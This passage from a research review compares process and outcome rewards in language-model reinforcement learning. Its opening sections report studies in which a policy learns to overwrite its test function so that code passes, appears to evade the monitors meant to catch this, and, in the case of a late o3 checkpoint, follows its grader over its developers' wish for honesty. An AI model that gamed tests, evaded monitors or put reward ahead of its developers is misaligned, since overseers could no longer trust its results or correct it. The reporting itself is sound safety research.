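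Programming gives a policy more room to exploit its reward. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, uses LeetCode problems and a deliberate flaw that lets a program replace the function that tests it. Before training, the model, Qwen3-4B, tried to replace the function in only 0.09% of responses. In every training run it learned to use the flaw, typically within 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its responses passed only because they replaced the function, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the function anyway.

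The benchmark compares two ways of using a monitor that flags suspicious responses. A penalty subtracts as much reward from a flagged response as a correct solution earns, while screening removes the response from the update. The penalty resembles a strict gate and screening resembles PROF's filter, although the monitors checked for tampering rather than bad steps.

With a perfect monitor, exploitation was close to zero under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both models also became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it kept correct solutions that also replaced the test, so training could still reinforce that behaviour.

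The trade-off was clearer with imperfect monitors. Across all monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four runs that screened out suspect responses, but in only one that penalised them. Penalties harmed programming ability slightly more, because a false alarm punishes good code instead of discarding it. These results suggest that dropping a suspect response is not always safer than penalising it.

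A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether using it as a penalty would prevent exploitation. A probe that read the model's internal activity was right 80% of the time during training, yet it prevented exploitation in all three runs. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs failed. A language-model judge with about 50% accuracy still gave some protection because it caught 85% to 95% of the real cases of exploitation.

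Policies also showed signs of having learned to evade monitors. In the runs where exploitation spread, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. One policy wrote much longer responses, which were harder for the judge to assess. With so few runs, this may be coincidence.

Training can also change how a model behaves on tasks with no obvious loophole. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. R1-Zero's outcome training may explain the difference, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

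In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models aim for reward itself. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. A model that follows its developers should become more honest after training on the first set than on the second.

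The late version did the opposite. In a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise, it broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, respectively. Preferences about coding style showed a similar trend. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

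Højmark and colleagues don't compare outcome rewards with process rewards, so their results don't favour either. A policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could do the same with a PRM. In its reasoning, the late o3 version sometimes acknowledged the conflict and still followed the grader, so legible reasoning doesn't prevent this behaviour, though it may help people notice it.

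### Protections tested in training

| Protection | Policies trained with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-step credit | Several, in two studies | Much later collapse than with summing, but still exploited |
| Verifier on a tenth of the problems | Several, in the same two studies | Stable in one study, unreliable in the other |
| PRM trained without labels | Three | No exploitation in two, milder exploitation in the third |
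| Conditional rewards | One | No exploitation during the run |
| Penalty from an imperfect monitor | One, on programming | Usually effective, with some loss of ability |
| Fine-tuning a PRM on successful attacks | None | Fewer and weaker attacks in static tests |

For developers who have reference answers, PAPO's method of applying process scores only to right answers is better supported by evidence than most of these protections. The unlabelled PRM and the conditional rewards matter most where reference answers are scarce, because they are the only protections here that kept some policies stable without a verifier. Neither has yet been tested in a run nearly as long as R1-Zero's, which had about 20 times as many steps as Gadetsky and colleagues' runs.

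## Whether and why the gains shrink with scale

Researchers have tested most of these hybrids on policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, in runs much shorter than R1-Zero's. Whether the gains would last at a larger scale may depend on whether developers train a larger policy, train the same policy for longer, or sample more responses to each problem. PROF, for example, got better and then worse as Ye and colleagues increased the number of samples, but we can't infer from that how it would do with a larger policy.

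### Gains by model size

The idea that the gains shrink as the policy grows comes mainly from PROF and VeriGate, whose gains were smaller with 7-billion-parameter policies than with 1.5-billion-parameter ones. Other studies that trained two sizes of policy had more mixed results. Each cell below gives accuracy with outcome rewards alone, then with the hybrid.

| Method | Smaller policy, % | Larger policy, % | Share of remaining errors removed, smaller → larger |
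|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | 1.5B: 37.2 → 40.2 (+3.0) | 7B: 49.9 → 51.7 (+1.8) | 4.8% → 3.6% |
| VeriGate | 1.5B: 24.8 → 27.8 (+3.0) | 7B: 42.0 → 43.6 (+1.6) | 4.0% → 2.8% |
| PROGRS | 1.5B: 30.7 → 35.6 (+4.9) | 7B: ahead on three benchmarks, behind on three | 7.1% → unclear |
| Step criteria of Xie and colleagues | 8B: 67.3 → 72.5 (+5.2) | 32B: 72.3 → 75.8 (+3.5) | 15.9% → 12.6% |
| TP-GRPO | 1.5B: 49.6 → 50.1 (+0.5) | 7B: 65.3 → 67.2 (+1.9) | 1.0% → 5.5% |
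| PURE, with some verified answers | 1.5B: 40.6 → 43.3 (+2.7) | 7B: 48.3 → 53.3 (+5.0) | 4.5% → 9.7% |
| PAPO, OlympiadBench only | 3B: 35.3 → 38.6 (+3.3) | 14B: 54.3 → 59.8 (+5.5) | 5.1% → 12.0% |

The gain shrank with scale for four methods and grew for three, so it doesn't always shrink. A stronger policy has fewer errors left to fix, so the last column divides each gain by the errors that remained after outcome-only training. This makes the declines less steep but doesn't reverse them.

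PROF's decline partly reflects a change of variant. The better variant filtered only right answers at the smaller size and both right and wrong answers at the larger one. The gain from filtering only right answers fell from 3.0 to 0.7 points, while the gain from filtering both fell from 2.4 to 1.8. On the three largest benchmarks, the lead of the better variant at each size fell only from 2.5 to 1.9 points, so most of the overall drop comes from AIME and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems.

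The two VeriGate runs differed in more than size. Agrawal and colleagues trained the larger model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and allowed it responses of 2,048 tokens instead of 512. About 70% of the larger model's gain comes from four more correct answers, one on AIME and three on AMC. The smaller model's gain also depends on the baseline. It was only 1.2 points over Dr. GRPO, less than the larger model's 1.6 points over plain GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report no Dr. GRPO result for the larger model.

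Controlled comparisons above 8 billion parameters are rare, and the two in the table gave opposite results. Both used a language model as judge, guided by a reference solution or criteria from GPT-5. There seem to be no comparable tests of a PRM at 14 billion parameters or more. *AnchorCredit* (2026) reports that more detailed credit helped models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, but the task was extracting product attributes, which involved no reasoning steps to score. He et al. observe that interest in process rewards declined after strong outcome-only results appeared, which may explain why so few large tests exist.

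### How uncertain the gains are

Suppose a policy solves 20% of AIME problems on average. With one attempt at each of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.2 × 0.8/30), or 7.3 points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Many studies therefore average 16 attempts per problem. If p_i is the chance of solving problem i, n is the number of problems and m is the number of attempts at each, then

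$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,m}$$

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. They give a more precise estimate of how the policy does on these 30 problems, but it might do better or worse on a different 30. If the policy solves three of the problems 90% of the time, six of them 55% of the time and the rest never, its average is 20%. Sixteen attempts per problem lower the standard error from 7.3 points to 5.9, and unlimited attempts would lower it only to 5.8.

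Some of this uncertainty cancels when researchers compare two methods on the same problems, but gains also vary from problem to problem. If a hybrid raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on three problems and leaves the other 27 unchanged, the average gain is 5 points with a standard error of about 2.7, even with unlimited attempts at each problem. Solving one more AIME problem on every attempt adds 3.3 points to the AIME score and nearly 0.6 to an average over six benchmarks, which is about a third of VeriGate's gain with the larger model.

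Results also vary between training runs. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 1,668 runs on six small models for *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* and fixed their main comparisons in advance. One intervention left the reward unchanged and chose training problems that the policy would solve about half the time. It improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by an average of 0.8 points over 60 random seeds (95% interval 0.4 to 1.1). That interval implies that the gain measured from a single pair of runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

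Showing that a gain shrinks requires comparing two pairs of runs, which raises the standard deviation to about 1.9 points. The gain falls by 1.2 points for PROF and 1.4 for VeriGate, and rises by 1.4 for TP-GRPO. If their runs vary as much as those of Singh and colleagues, chance could easily produce all three changes. Ye and colleagues report no repeated seeds.

Running 60 seeds did not remove the uncertainty from Singh and colleagues' choice of 200 test problems. When they also allowed for that uncertainty, the interval for the 0.8-point gain reached zero in every study. They had to test the models on 1,543 more problems to confirm the gain.

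Tuning the baseline can improve accuracy as much as changing the method. Doubling the learning rate for outcome-only training raised accuracy by 1.9 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, matching the gain from selecting training problems. The same change lowered accuracy by about three points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so researchers have to tune the baseline separately at each size.

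Most of the policies in the table also come from the Qwen family, whose models may have been trained on some of the benchmark problems. PROF's and VeriGate's main PRM is also a Qwen model. PROF helped a Llama model too, but Ye and colleagues tested only one size. Singh and colleagues' rule correctly predicted which Qwen models would benefit from their choice of problems, but it failed on a small Llama model.

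### Fewer flaws left to remove

If the gains do shrink, one possible reason is that outcome-only training already fixes most of what a process signal would fix. In Ye and colleagues' audit of 7-billion-parameter models, only 8% of correct answers still had flawed reasoning after outcome-only training. Even a perfect method could have lowered that share by only eight percentage points, and PROF lowered it by two. If larger policies end up with fewer flaws, a hybrid that removes the same fraction of them will improve reasoning quality by less.

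Nobody audited the smaller PROF model, so we don't know whether it had more flaws to remove. Xie and colleagues found wrong steps in half of Qwen3-8B's correct answers on training problems, which suggests that plenty of flaws remain at this size.

VeriGate's results fit this explanation poorly. If Agrawal and colleagues' counts of all-wrong groups are right, the fallback had nearly as many chances to help the larger model as the smaller one, yet the larger model gained about half as much.

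### A scorer that stays the same size

Ye et al. and Agrawal et al. each used the same 7-billion-parameter PRM for both sizes of policy. It was almost five times as large as the smaller policy but no larger than the bigger one. A stronger policy may also make subtler mistakes or exploit the PRM's weaknesses sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against one fixed judge model, then used a separate model to rate their responses. When the judge reasoned in writing before scoring, the largest policy's ratings peaked highest but were the first to decline, after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended. When the judge gave only its verdict, larger policies did better.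 The judge rated whole responses, so a model that scores each reasoning step might behave differently.

Other results suggest that scorer size affects the gains but doesn't determine them alone. When Ye and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy with a PRM of only 1.5 billion parameters, PROF's best lead over outcome-only training was 1.1 points instead of 1.8. PAPO's gain grew between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

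### Traces that backtrack

Modern reasoning models often try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A PRM that looks for the first wrong step provides little useful signal after it, because it treats every later step as invalid. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, so they contain no examples of recovery.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a PRM called RSP that allows for recovery. For each step t, it estimates the chance α_t that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning (a "break"), and the chance β_t that it corrects or replaces faulty reasoning (a "repair"). The probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error is then

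$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose a response to the train problem begins with 150 × 4 = 600, which RSP gives a 90% chance of being a break. Starting from p = 1, the probability of valid reasoning falls to 0.1. The next step rejects this result and calculates the speed correctly. With a repair chance of 0.8 and a break chance of 0.05, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. Without repair, it would fall to 0.095 and could not rise again.

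RSP learns from a fifth of PRM800K's step-labelled solutions, mixed with three times as many solutions that have only outcome labels. The outcome label applies to the final state, which depends on all the earlier estimates, so the label helps train those estimates too.

A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with RSP averaged 65.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for outcome-only training and 63.2% for RSP with the repair chance fixed at zero. Step scores counted only when every answer in a group was wrong. The support for modelling recovery is weaker than the averages suggest, because the whole gain over outcome-only training came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five benchmarks, outcome-only training was slightly ahead, with 70.9% against 70.7%.

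The trained scorer also depends less on earlier steps than its design suggests. The previous state's influence on the next one is 1 − α_t − β_t, which had a median of only 0.09. RSP therefore seems to score the reasoning largely from scratch at each step.

RSP provides evidence that combining the two kinds of label keeps helping as the scorer grows. At every size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, a scorer trained on both did better than one trained on step labels alone, whether it guided a search, chose among solutions, located errors or trained a policy. But the policy in the training experiments always had 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a hybrid reward keeps helping as the policy grows.

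Backtracking is also unlikely to explain the declines in PROF and VeriGate, because their larger policies could write at most 4,096 and 2,048 tokens, respectively. TP-GRPO used models that write long traces with false starts, yet its gain grew with model size. It scores whole "thoughts" instead of single steps, which may have helped.

### Spending the computation on samples instead

Step scores take computation that could go into more attempts or more updates. Singh and colleagues measured this trade-off for step rewards based on repeated completions. They cut each response at five points, had the policy continue four times from each, and rewarded each segment for the change in the share of continuations that succeeded. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the result depended entirely on what they held equal:

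| Equal amount of | Lead over outcome-only training, points |
|---|---|
| Updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates, while the step-reward method made 50. Cutting the continuations from four to one reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. At equal tokens, the deficit with four continuations was 8.0, 9.1 and 10.0 points for policies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though with only three seeds each. In a separate set of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no version of the step reward beat the average gain from outcome-only training.

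These results count heavily against scoring steps by repeated completions, but less against a trained PRM, which can score a whole response in one pass. Singh and colleagues' closest test to a trained PRM used a small learned predictor of success. At equal tokens, training with this predictor ended within two points of outcome-only training. At equal training time, its two versions trailed by 0.7 and 1.2 points, because running and refitting the predictor made training about a quarter slower. But the predictor estimated the chance of a right answer and didn't check whether the steps were valid.

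PROF holds up better, staying almost two points ahead of GRPO at equal total computation with 16 samples per problem and a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its lead was especially large on problems that the untrained model never solved. Ye and colleagues also added the filter to RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers. Doubling the samples from four to eight raised average accuracy from 35.3% to 37.8%, and training on only the best four of eight raised it to 39.3%. More sampling could account for about 60% of the combined gain.

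*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) suggests why extra samples can partly replace step scores. When several responses in a group begin with the same words, the shared opening receives credit or blame from all of them. Suppose three responses to the train problem begin by calculating the speed, and two finish correctly. If right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, the shared calculation gets a net +1 and the mistaken ending gets −1. Larger groups should contain more shared openings, so outcome rewards alone would more often distinguish good steps from bad ones.

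### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

Detailed rewards might help a policy learn faster without changing how good it eventually becomes. A short run can't distinguish the two. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate them by fitting a curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

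Here C is the computation used so far, R_0 is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

Suppose two methods start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1. One reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours and the other after 2,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster method leads by 6.7 points (40.0% against 33.3%). Its lead falls to 2.1 points after 16,000 GPU-hours and 0.4 after 100,000. A study that stopped after 1,000 GPU-hours would report a large improvement that mostly disappears with longer training.

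Khatri and colleagues found that several common changes, such as how the trainer standardises advantages, mainly affected how fast performance improved. Others raised the performance ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little computation did worse when the researchers extended the curves. They didn't list process rewards among the choices they varied, so whether these mainly affect speed or raise the ceiling is an open question.

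With Singh and colleagues' choice of training problems, the smallest model scored 1.9 points higher than with outcome-only training at the planned budget, but only 0.5 points higher at twice that budget.

Some evidence suggests that process rewards do more than speed up learning. PRIME was still ahead after 800 steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. With outcome rewards alone, the reward stopped rising after about 200 steps and the policy's entropy fell to about 0.12. With process rewards added, entropy stayed around 0.18, the reward kept rising and the final accuracy was higher. Process rewards may have raised the accuracy the policy could reach by keeping its responses varied, although a better-tuned outcome-only run might also have avoided the entropy collapse.

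These runs are short by the standards of large-scale training. Khatri and colleagues usually ignore the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run when fitting their curves, because accuracy isn't predictable before then. All 1,668 of Singh and colleagues' runs together took 1,468 GPU-hours, though on different hardware.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Possible reason for a shrinking gain | Result that would support it |
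|---|---|
| Outcome rewards already remove the flaws | Larger policies have fewer flawed right answers after outcome-only training, and the gain falls in step |
| The scorer falls behind | A larger or regularly retrained scorer restores the gain |
| Backtracking confuses the scorer | At one policy size, the gain falls as traces get longer, and a scorer that models repair restores it |
| Sampling does as much | The lead disappears when outcome-only training gets the same total computation |
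| Process rewards only speed up learning | The two accuracy curves meet when both runs continue until they level off |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A useful experiment would train policies of at least three sizes from two model families, once with a fixed scorer and once with a scorer that grows with the policy. It would need several seeds, a tuned baseline at each size and more than a thousand test problems. No published study seems to have done this, probably because the larger runs would be expensive.

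### A large system that grades whole proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) is the clearest sign that rewarding reasoning can work at large scale. Its proof writer started from a far larger model than any policy in the table. A language model grades the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

DeepSeek first trained the grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored, with a reward of one minus the gap between its score and theirs. The grader could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing a fault that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy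 in the scores.

The proof writer also has to assess its own work. Apart from a formatting check, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score and m is the rating of its self-assessment. A flawed proof with s = 0 earns nothing if the writer claims that it is perfect, but up to 0.24 if the writer correctly identifies the flaws. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

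DeepSeek also addressed the problem of a fixed scorer by retraining the grader, as the writer improved, on new proofs that were hard to judge. To label these proofs, it ran the grader many times and had the second model check every reported fault. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

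The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not DeepSeek's own grader, marked these proofs. The results depended on extensive search, in which the system started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

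Proofs differ from the problems in the other studies because the reasoning is the outcome, so a flawed argument for a true statement is a failed proof. Response B's right answer from flawed working has no equivalent in proofs, so developers don't have to decide how much weight to give the steps when the grades for the steps and the answer conflict.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is therefore good evidence that a learned grader of reasoning can remain useful as a large policy improves. It doesn't show that such a grader would add anything where a verifier already works, since it has no outcome-only run for comparison. The grader also gives one score to the whole proof, so the results don't show whether scoring individual steps would help. Nor does the paper report training a proof writer against a frozen grader, so it's unclear how much retraining the grader mattered.

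## Results outside mathematics

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics. The exceptions are a few gated rewards for programming and for questions about images. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that their findings might not hold in other domains, where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. In practice, it can also be difficult to find something to check a step against. A logic puzzle may have a known derivation, a search task has the retrieved documents, and an interactive task has the record of what the policy did, but many subjects have none of these.

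### Logic puzzles with known derivations

A program that generates a puzzle can also generate its derivation, which allows an exact check of every step. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such puzzles to compare process weights on a 107-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The puzzles are stories in which people buy, lend, break and repair objects. A deductive question might ask who owns an object at the end. An abductive question asks the model to infer an event or starting fact that the story leaves out. If Ann owns a cup at the start and Ben later sells it to Carl, the story must be missing an event that passed the cup from Ann to Ben. Two other types of question involve family relationships.

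The reward is a correctness gate:

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The process reward P is 1 if the whole derivation matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues tried six values of its weight λ, from 0 to 1, with two mixtures of training problems. With λ at 0, a pure outcome reward, reinforcement learning made the model worse at abductive questions than it had been after pretraining. This happened with both mixtures, and a λ of 0.2 was enough to prevent it. Deductive questions improved most at 0.8. The other two types also improved, but their gains fluctuated at weights above 0.2.

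GRPO's rescaling may explain why such a small weight worked. When every answer in a group is right, the rescaling cancels the weight λ, so λ = 0.2 separates matching from non-matching derivations as strongly as λ = 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both its answer and its derivation matched the expected ones, which weakens the result as evidence against outcome rewards. The outcome-trained model may have given as many right answers as before, but with derivations that didn't match. Each setting also had only one training run.

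Process rewards also did not protect abductive reasoning in every case. In their main experiments, which used a weight of 0.8, the researchers tested the model on difficulty levels left out of its reinforcement learning. After training on six of the ten mixtures, the model solved significantly fewer abductive questions at these levels than the pretrained model did, with 128 attempts per question.

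Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, found no process reward that helped. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons, such as two burritos costing 12 dollars less than two crab cakes. Half of the problems lack a necessary link, so the right answer is "Unknown". The second task asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of if–then rules.

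They tried several ways of designing the process reward:

- They divided the reasoning into steps at sentence ends, at line breaks or at explicit tags.
- They scored the steps with a judge model, with a program that matched intermediate values, or with heuristics based on the policy's entropy.
- They gave the reasoning its own reward, or combined process and outcome rewards in a weighted sum.

None of these gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either task. The researchers don't report scores for the attempts, so it is unclear whether any came close.

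### Why the two logic studies disagree

The policies started from very different levels of ability. Zhu and colleagues had pretrained theirs on 3.2 million stories of the same kind, so it already succeeded 42% of the time on deductive problems of medium difficulty. In the other study, the 3-billion-parameter model initially answered only 0.7% of the answerable price problems correctly, but 18.9% of the unanswerable ones, for which the right answer was "Unknown". If all problems of each kind were equally hard, a group of five responses would contain a right answer about 65% of the time on an unanswerable problem and less than 4% of the time on an answerable one. Training would therefore mostly reinforce "Unknown". After outcome-only GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" to every problem and scored exactly 50%.

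A good process reward should help in this situation by crediting partial progress, as VeriGate's fallback does in mathematics. It should help even more on the if–then task, where a guess is right half the time and an outcome reward often reinforces bad reasoning. The process reward's failure on that task is evidence against the general case for process rewards. A lack of right answers can't fully explain the failure, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 78.3% on the task with outcome rewards alone.

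The quality of the check is a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues' policy had learned during pretraining to write derivations in a fixed form, which a program could compare with the reference state by state, while the Qwen models wrote more freely. Liu and colleagues found that even a plausible reward for one of their tasks helped little with the other. They also measured final answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues required matching derivations, so a process reward could succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

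Their method, ANCHOR, did help. The trainer adds a worked example, the reference derivation, to each group of responses as if the policy had written it. If the policy's five responses are all wrong, the reference gets an advantage of about +2.24 and each wrong response gets −0.45. With ANCHOR, the three models scored between 60.6% and 99.3% on the price task and between 78.3% and 86.0% on the if–then task. Where correct derivations are available, showing them to the policy may therefore work better than using them to score its steps.

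### Search steps and retrieved documents

A search agent answers questions by alternating between reasoning and querying a search engine. Each query marks a natural boundary between steps, and the documents it returns can be checked. The usual tests use factual questions, many of them "multi-hop", meaning that the answer depends on facts from several documents. The main score is exact match, the share of answers that match a reference answer apart from minor formatting.

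Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, whereas ReasonRAG scores each step by how well the final answers that follow from it match the reference. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested both with the same document collection. ReasonRAG averaged 32.6% across five benchmarks and Search-R1 averaged 32.0%, although ReasonRAG led on only two of the five. Its overall lead depends on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without it, Search-R1 would be about half a point ahead. This comparison gives little reason to prefer either method.

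Other methods differ in what they check. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LeTS*, use simple comparisons between sets of documents. When an attempt reaches the right answer, each search earns 1 minus its greatest overlap with an earlier search. If two searches return five documents each and share three, the overlap is 3/7 and the second search earns 0.57. When an attempt falls short, its searches earn credit for finding the same documents as a successful attempt at the same question. The trainer standardises these scores within each attempt and uses them to adjust the outcome advantage:

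$$A_{i,j} = \bigl(1 + \operatorname{sgn}(A_i)\,\lambda\,\hat{r}_{i,j}\bigr)A_i$$

Here A_i is the outcome advantage of attempt i and r̂ is the standardised score of its step j. With λ at 0.1, a step with a score of 1.5 gets an advantage of +1.15 instead of +1 in a good attempt and −0.85 instead of −1 in a bad one. An adjustment of this size leaves the step's advantage negative in a bad attempt.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with LeTS averaged 41.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 39.0% for ReSearch, a similar method that uses only outcome rewards. Most of that gain comes from 11 more correct answers on Bamboogle. If every question in the four benchmarks counted equally, the gain would be about 0.6 points. The drop in average searches per question, from 3.0 to 2.1, is more convincing. LeTS seems mainly to stop the model from looking up the same things twice.

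The agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), called FactAgent, writes down facts from the documents it retrieves and answers from that list. The trainer groups facts that mean the same thing and estimates how useful each one is. If a fact appears in N attempts at a question and S of those succeed, its value is

$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar{R}$$

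where R̄ is the average outcome reward for the group. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and a fact appears in three of the successful ones and nowhere else. Its estimated success rate is 3.5/4, or 0.875, and its value is +0.375. The added constants prevent a few lucky attempts from pushing the estimate all the way to 1. A step's reward depends on how much its new facts raise the total value of the list, and the search that found them receives 20% of the credit.

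This formula measures whether a fact tends to accompany right answers, not whether the fact is true or appears in the document. If every attempt earns zero, R̄ is 0 and every new fact has a positive value, with the rarest facts worth the most. A policy could then earn process reward on hard questions by recording irrelevant facts. If every attempt succeeds, every fact has a slightly negative value.

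FactAgent had the largest measured benefit from a process reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, exact match over seven benchmarks was 51.2% with the process reward and 40.5% without it. On multi-hop questions, the figures were 45.8% and 31.4%. Part of this difference comes from the agent's unusual design. It must record facts before answering, and the final answer is a poor guide to which facts it should record. The outcome-only version did worse than Search-R1, which scored 43.2% with the same document index. With the process reward, FactAgent beat ReSearch, the best competing method, by 3.2 points.

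Kim and colleagues come closest to checking whether a step is sound. They had a 32-billion-parameter model label the steps in 31,728 attempts at 2,000 questions by whether the reasoning was valid and supported by the documents. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM to write an explanation and a verdict for each step. Unlike PRM800K's labels, the labels here continue past the first mistake, because a search agent can recover from a bad query with a better one.

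To train the policy, they compared several possible next steps from the same point. The value of a step s was

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + \alpha\,\hat{r}(s)$$

where Q̄ is the average value of the attempts that continue from it, r̂ is the PRM's verdict (0 or 1), and α is a weight. The policy then learned from 15,877 pairs of better and worse steps through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better step in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't keep finding new text that the PRM overrates, as it can during GRPO.

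PRO-Step averaged 34.5% on the five benchmarks, 2.5 points more than Search-R1. It used 5,000 training questions, while Search-R1 reports using about 170,000. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller, because PRO-Step also labels steps and explores many continuations of each question.

### What the search ablations isolate

| Method | Process signal | Exact match without it, % | Exact match with it, % | Test questions |
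|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS | Overlap between retrieved documents | 22.2 | 23.2 | MuSiQue |
| PRO-Step | PRM's verdict on each step | 32.7 | 34.5 | Five benchmarks |
| FactAgent | Success rate of recorded facts | 40.5 | 51.2 | Seven benchmarks |

The PRO-Step ablation is the most informative about reasoning. Without the PRM, the policy still learns from Q̄ which steps tend to lead to right answers, so the 1.8-point difference is the benefit of also scoring whether a step is valid and supported. The other two ablations compare step credit with no step credit, and neither method scores validity.

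How the policy learned from the step data mattered more than whether the PRM helped produce it. When Kim and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the better steps, it averaged 30.2%. A method that used the step labels without pairing them scored 28.0%, and both results were below Search-R1's. Adding steps that the policy had rewritten using the PRM's feedback lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, apparently because the rewritten attempts no longer resembled the policy's usual searches.

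Baseline scores also vary between studies. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, Search-R1 scored 34.9% in Kim and colleagues' comparison and 41.4% in FactAgent's. The two studies used different retrievers, among other things. PRO-Step's largest lead over Search-R1, 9.2 points, was on this benchmark, so that lead might be much smaller in another setup.

### Agents acting in an environment

An agent that shops online or moves around a simulated house leaves a record of its actions and their effects. A judge can use that record to assess a step even without a reference solution.

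*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (November 2026) describes a simple method called DM-PRM. For each step, the trainer asks an existing decision model one yes/no question, standardises the answers and adds them to the advantage. The method doesn't require step labels or training a scorer. When every attempt fails, the answers can still distinguish between them.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On WebShop, GRPO with DM-PRM reached ordinary GRPO's final success rate in half as many iterations, and the trained agents bought the right product more often. On ALFWorld, agents explored instead of getting stuck in loops and reached their goals in fewer steps.

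The title is too broad for results from two benchmarks and one policy size. Each iteration requires calls to an outside service, so halving the number of iterations doesn't halve the cost. Each new environment also requires its own question, and sometimes a separate baseline for each kind of action. This is much less work than labelling steps, but someone still has to decide what makes a step good.

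*ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that require several tools, compares scorers instead of training methods. PRMs were better than ORMs at picking out successful attempts, by 19% for base models and 11% for fine-tuned ones. Like OpenAI's early result in mathematics, this doesn't show how the scorers would perform as training rewards. Fan and colleagues' weaker results on agent tasks are another reason for caution.

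### Explanations for poor transfer

One explanation is that subjects outside mathematics have no agreed notion of a step. In the studies above, a step can be a search, an action, a recorded fact or a change in who owns an object. Process rewards did help in tasks with clear boundaries between steps, such as search and shopping. But Liu and colleagues' policies marked their own steps with tags, and process rewards still failed. Clear boundaries may be necessary, but they don't provide a reliable way to judge each step.

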